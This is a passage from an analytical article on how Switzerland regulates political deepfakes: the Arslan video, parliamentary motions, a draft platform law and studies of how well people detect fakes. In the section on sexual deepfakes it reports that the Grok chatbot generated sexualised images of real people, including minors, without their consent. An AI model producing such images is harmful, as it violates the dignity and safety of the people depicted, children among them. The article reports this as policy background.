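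The study treated the technology as more than a threat. In an interview, SocietyByte's *Deepfakes and manipulated reality* (2024), Reinhard Riedl of the Bern University of Applied Sciences, who accompanied the project, listed film, museums, schools and music among the technology's possible uses. Overall, the study recommended a mix of measures. This is sensible, but it does not settle the political argument, since supporters and opponents of a new law can both accept a mix and still disagree about whether it should include the law.

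If voters could reliably spot deepfakes, there would be less need to regulate them. *Is this real?*, a paper on how easily people and machines fall for deepfakes, reports that people's accuracy with video ranged from 58 to 89% across earlier studies. The lowest result is not much better than guessing, which would get about half right if there were equal numbers of real and fake videos. With still pictures of faces, participants in some studies did no better than chance, and in others they averaged 60 to 65%. They also tended to overestimate their own ability.

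These figures may well be too optimistic for an election. People in such experiments usually know they are looking for fakes, unlike someone scrolling through Instagram. Deepfakes have also improved since many of the experiments took place.

### Parliament rejects a deepfake law, May 2025

Raphaël Mahaim, a Green member of the National Council, had asked for deepfake rules before Arslan became a target. His motion of 4 May 2023 would have required the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, to propose legal changes on the use of deepfakes in public life. The Federal Council opposed the motion, arguing that criminal and civil law had no gaps and that, abroad, only the draft of the EU's AI Act contained a specific rule on deepfakes.

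By the time the National Council debated the motion, the government had also decided to implement the Council of Europe's AI convention of May 2024 and not to copy the EU's comprehensive AI law. *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, a briefing by the law firm Wenger Vieli, calls this a lean approach, meant to encourage innovation while protecting fundamental rights.

The National Council rejected the motion by 111 votes to 70 on 6 May 2025, four days after its Immunity Committee had decided by a single vote to expose Glarner to prosecution. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, reports the debate. Mahaim wanted compulsory labelling to prevent large-scale deception, but said that satire, photomontage, criticism and art should remain possible. Albert Rösti, the minister answering for the government, asked parliament to wait for the AI bill, to which members could add proposals on deepfakes.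 He thought regulating too quickly was more dangerous than regulating too slowly.

The government's claim that there were no gaps in the law seems reasonable in Arslan's case, because a court stopped Glarner within a day under a general article of the Civil Code, but less so when the poster is anonymous or the victim cannot afford a lawyer.

The problem with Mahaim's proposal is different. Glarner had already labelled his video, so a compulsory label would have changed nothing unless the law also specified how large it had to be and how long it had to stay on screen. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found experimentally that labels did not enable people to look more closely and see a video's flaws for themselves. Viewers therefore have to trust whoever applied the label, and they may dismiss a warning as politically biased. This would be more of a problem if a platform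 labelled a politician's clip than if the politician did, because viewers have little reason to doubt a politician who admits that his own video is artificial.

A missing label would nevertheless be easier to prove than the intention to harm that the existing offence requires. A campaign that left out the label could be penalised without a long argument about honour or humour, and the law could be written so that prosecutors would not need a complaint from the person shown. The rule would catch careless, unlabelled campaign material more often than people who set out to deceive and hide their names, but it would still cover a lot because parties produce so much campaign material.

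The Federal Department of Justice was due to present the AI draft by the end of 2026. Its Federal Office of Justice invited participants to a working day on 27 October 2025 to discuss how to implement the convention, according to the office's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). Rösti had named transparency as one of the areas that needed legal measures, so this bill is the most likely place for a labelling duty. The consultation draft is an early step, since parliament debates a bill only after the government has considered the responses.

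### The draft platform law

The Federal Council ordered a draft law on communication platforms in April 2023 and sent it out for consultation on 29 October 2025. Hunkeler (2026), a legal analysis in a University of Fribourg newsletter, notes that the project was almost three years old by then.

The draft applies only to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the resident population use every month, currently about 900,000 people. BAKOM mentions Instagram and X, where Glarner posted, as examples of influential platforms, but the rules would cover each only if it reached that threshold. The platforms would have to let users report certain content, decide on reports promptly and explain their decisions. The draft creates no new offences and does not let authorities delete posts themselves.

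It would probably have done little for Arslan. The reporting duty covers a closed list of offences that the government associates with hate speech, such as calumny, insult and incitement to hatred. Identity misuse is not among the examples in BAKOM's summary, and it fits the list's aim poorly. Arslan would have had a better chance reporting the video as calumny, which means knowingly spreading false and damaging claims about someone. Even then, the platform would have had no fixed deadline to respond. If she had disagreed with its answer, an outside dispute body would have had 90 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the election was six days away.

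Glarner might have benefited more from the draft, which would have entitled him to a notice, reasons and an internal appeal under human supervision if Instagram had removed his video on its own initiative. The government intended this, because its main aim is to protect users' freedom of expression against arbitrary decisions by platforms. BAKOM also acknowledges that companies may delete too much to avoid liability.

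The Swiss draft would require large platforms to assess every year whether their services harm public debate, elections and referendums. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, it would not oblige them to reduce the risks they find. It would also give researchers access to platform data, which could have helped establish how many people saw the Arslan video.

The Social Democrats' response to the consultation, SP Schweiz's *Stellungnahme zum Bundesgesetz über Kommunikationsplattformen und Suchmaschinen (KomPG)* (2026), blamed platform companies for eroding democratic debate by favouring opinion and disinformation over checked facts. In its response, the DSI, a University of Zurich initiative on the digital society, wanted the law to cover non-commercial services and large closed groups as well. Covering closed groups could matter in an election, because a fake that spreads through a chat group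 with thousands of members can reach more voters than many public posts.

The business federation economiesuisse supported better enforcement of existing law but wanted the new law to stay narrow. Its *Plattformregulierung* (2026) objects to BAKOM's proposed powers, the possible blocking of websites and the threatened fines. In 2025, Andreas Gafner, a member of the National Council, had submitted a parliamentary question whose title urged the government to take American criticism of free speech in the EU seriously. The concern about free speech is fair, since a platform that faces heavy fines has good reason to delete a borderline joke about a candidate. But leaving the matter to the platforms does not guarantee free speech either, because they can delete the same joke under their own rules without explaining why.

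The latest documented step is this consultation, which drew its responses in February 2026. The Federal Council must evaluate them before it sends a bill to parliament. Rather than wait for that bill, Mahaim submitted a parliamentary initiative in 2025 with his own fully drafted platform law.

### Sexual deepfakes change the politics

In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Users spread them mainly on X. Mahaim responded with another motion, and this time the National Council adopted it, in June 2026, with no votes against (Netzwoche, *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes*, 2026). The government, which had opposed his first motion, supported this one. The motion then went to the Council of States.

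The motion would require providers of generative AI to assess, before launching a product, whether people can use it to make sexualised deepfakes. If so, they would have to build in safeguards, and a new body could check their work and impose penalties. Mahaim argued that prosecuting people afterwards is not enough, because AI tools can produce and spread such images faster than anyone can remove them.

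The motion would not cover political deepfakes, although his argument would apply to them too. An AI provider can refuse all requests to undress a real person and lose very little of value. Deciding which fake speeches by politicians are unlawful would be much harder, since the same tool can produce a deceptive endorsement and an obvious parody. A rule strict enough to stop the Arslan video at that stage would probably also stop a lot of legitimate satire.

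Fabio Regazzi, a member of the Council of States, has filed a motion for a national strategy against the misuse of people's images. Kinderschutz Schweiz (2026), a child protection organisation, listed the motion as due for debate on 16 March 2026. Its title is broad enough to include politicians, but Regazzi's arguments for it concern fake nude pictures and the blackmail of children. A strategy would also not give anyone a new right over the use of their face, and Arslan could already rely on the Civil Code for that.

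There has also been a call for a new criminal offence. Schläppi points out that Switzerland has no specific offence for pornographic deepfakes of adults, and contrasts this with a German bill, submitted to the Bundestag in August 2025, on violating personal rights through digital falsification. A similar Swiss offence could also cover political fakes and would remove some of the doubt about what counts as "using" an identity. However, it would not have brought a quicker result in Glarner's case, where sixteen months passed before prosecutors asked parliament to lift his immunity.

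A broader proposal reached parliament in 2026. According to Romy (2026), in *Switzerland Today*, a parliamentary initiative would make political lying a crime. Such a law would be hard to apply, as the Arslan video shows. The clip contains a falsehood because Arslan never said the words, but Glarner could argue that he lied to nobody because he had declared it artificial. Judges would also have to rule on ordinary campaign claims, where exaggeration is common and the truth is often disputed.

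### Would voters have believed it?

Defenders of clips like Glarner's can argue that no sensible viewer would believe that a Green politician was campaigning for the SVP. A study published on 18 September 2026 in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* offers some support for this argument. Nejc Plohl and five colleagues at universities in Slovenia and Italy and the organisation DEXAI conducted the experiment, which Wannenmacher (2026) describes in *Deepfakes wirken glaubwürdiger, wenn sie genau ins bekannte Bild passen*.

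The researchers used eight deepfakes, each about a minute long, of Greta Thunberg, Donald Trump, Justin Trudeau and Viktor Orbán talking about climate or migration. They varied the technical quality and how well the words matched the speaker's known views. The participants were 1,124 adults living in Britain (480), Italy (323) and Slovenia (321).

Participants were less likely to recognise the videos as fake when they were technically better and the statements suited the speaker. They also rated these videos more favourably, but were not significantly more willing to share them. Participants who liked the person shown were worse at detecting the fakes, agreed with them more and were more willing to share them. Those who rated their own media literacy highly were better at detecting the fakes. The experiment relied on what people said they would do and did not measure real sharing.

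So a fake Arslan who demands expulsions should be easier to catch than one who demands open borders. This supports Glarner's case, but only to a limited extent. The finding compares two kinds of fake and does not show that everybody recognises the implausible kind. It also involved four of the most famous politicians and activists in the world. A voter in Aargau who had never heard of Arslan could not notice that the video contradicted her views, and would only see a politician asking for SVP votes.

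The result is also a warning for future campaigns, because a deepfake that exaggerates a politician's real position would deceive voters more effectively than one that reverses it. A fake in which Arslan promised to stop all deportations might have worried undecided voters and fitted what many already believed about the Greens. People are often advised to check whether a statement sounds typical of the speaker, but that check would make such a fake more convincing.

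It is less clear how much deepfakes change votes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on beliefs, memories and behaviour, criticises several studies for asking people whether they had recently shared a deepfake and later learned it was a hoax, because the question misses people who never found out.

### Harm to the person shown

If every viewer had read and believed Glarner's label, the video would not have misled voters about Arslan. She would still have had to see her face and voice used without her consent to campaign for a party she opposes, with a script about expelling people who came from the country where she was born. To deny the clip, she also had to draw attention to it.

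BAKOM says hate speech can drive people out of public debate. Deepfakes that nobody believes might have a similar effect if candidates come to expect them whenever they speak on migration.

This argument could also condemn a lot of ordinary satire. Impressionists often put words into politicians' mouths, and hardly anyone thinks they should ask for permission. One difference is that a deepfake can pass for a real recording once its label is removed, while an impression is still recognizable without its title. But that is again a worry about deception. The remaining objection is that the deepfake uses the politician's own likeness, and people can reasonably disagree about how much protection someone in public office should have against that.

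Labelling is therefore not enough. It informs voters, but the person shown in a deepfake also needs a right to object, with an exception for satire. Mahaim's first motion was mainly about informing voters. Swiss civil law already provides a right to object, at least for people who can find whoever posted the deepfake and pay for a lawyer.

### Later campaigns and the 2027 elections

Two referendum campaigns in 2026 tested other parts of the law. The first concerned the SVP's initiative to keep the population below ten million. According to Graber's *Bot-Einsatz bei der Abstimmung zur 10-Millionen-Schweiz*, opponents received a flood of comments, deepfakes and hate messages, and the authorities suspected right-wing extremists. That suspicion does not implicate the SVP. An order like the one from Basel would be of little use against such attacks, because the victims would first have to find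 out whom to sue.

In September 2026 the SVP's youth wing promoted the neutrality initiative with a fake item from *Tagesschau*, the main news programme of the public broadcaster SRF. Kleinschmidt (2026), in *SVP teilt gefälschten «Tagesschau»-Beitrag*, reports that the video used SRF's logo and the programme's opening sequence. Nothing in the report indicates that AI was involved, so the video should not count as a deepfake. Ordinary editing software is enough to add a logo and a copied intro, and a labelling law limited to AI would not cover a video made that way. The FDP made much the same point about Photoshop in 2023.

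In 2025 the Social Democrat Samuel Bendahan asked the government in Parliament how it would protect the next federal elections, in October 2027, from oligarchs, technology giants and undemocratic foreign powers. BAKOM lists his question among those that touch on platform regulation, but the draft law would have to move unusually fast to help by then. After the consultation, the government must present a bill, both chambers must debate it, and opponents have a period in which they can demand a referendum. Preparing for a law to take effect can take years even after that. Parliament passed a law in September 2022 that requires video platforms to provide a way to report content harmful to minors, and BAKOM expected that duty to take effect only in mid-2027.

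The AI bill is at an even earlier stage. A candidate targeted by a deepfake in 2027 will therefore most likely depend on the same Civil Code article and untested criminal offence as Arslan did, along with any voluntary agreement between the parties.
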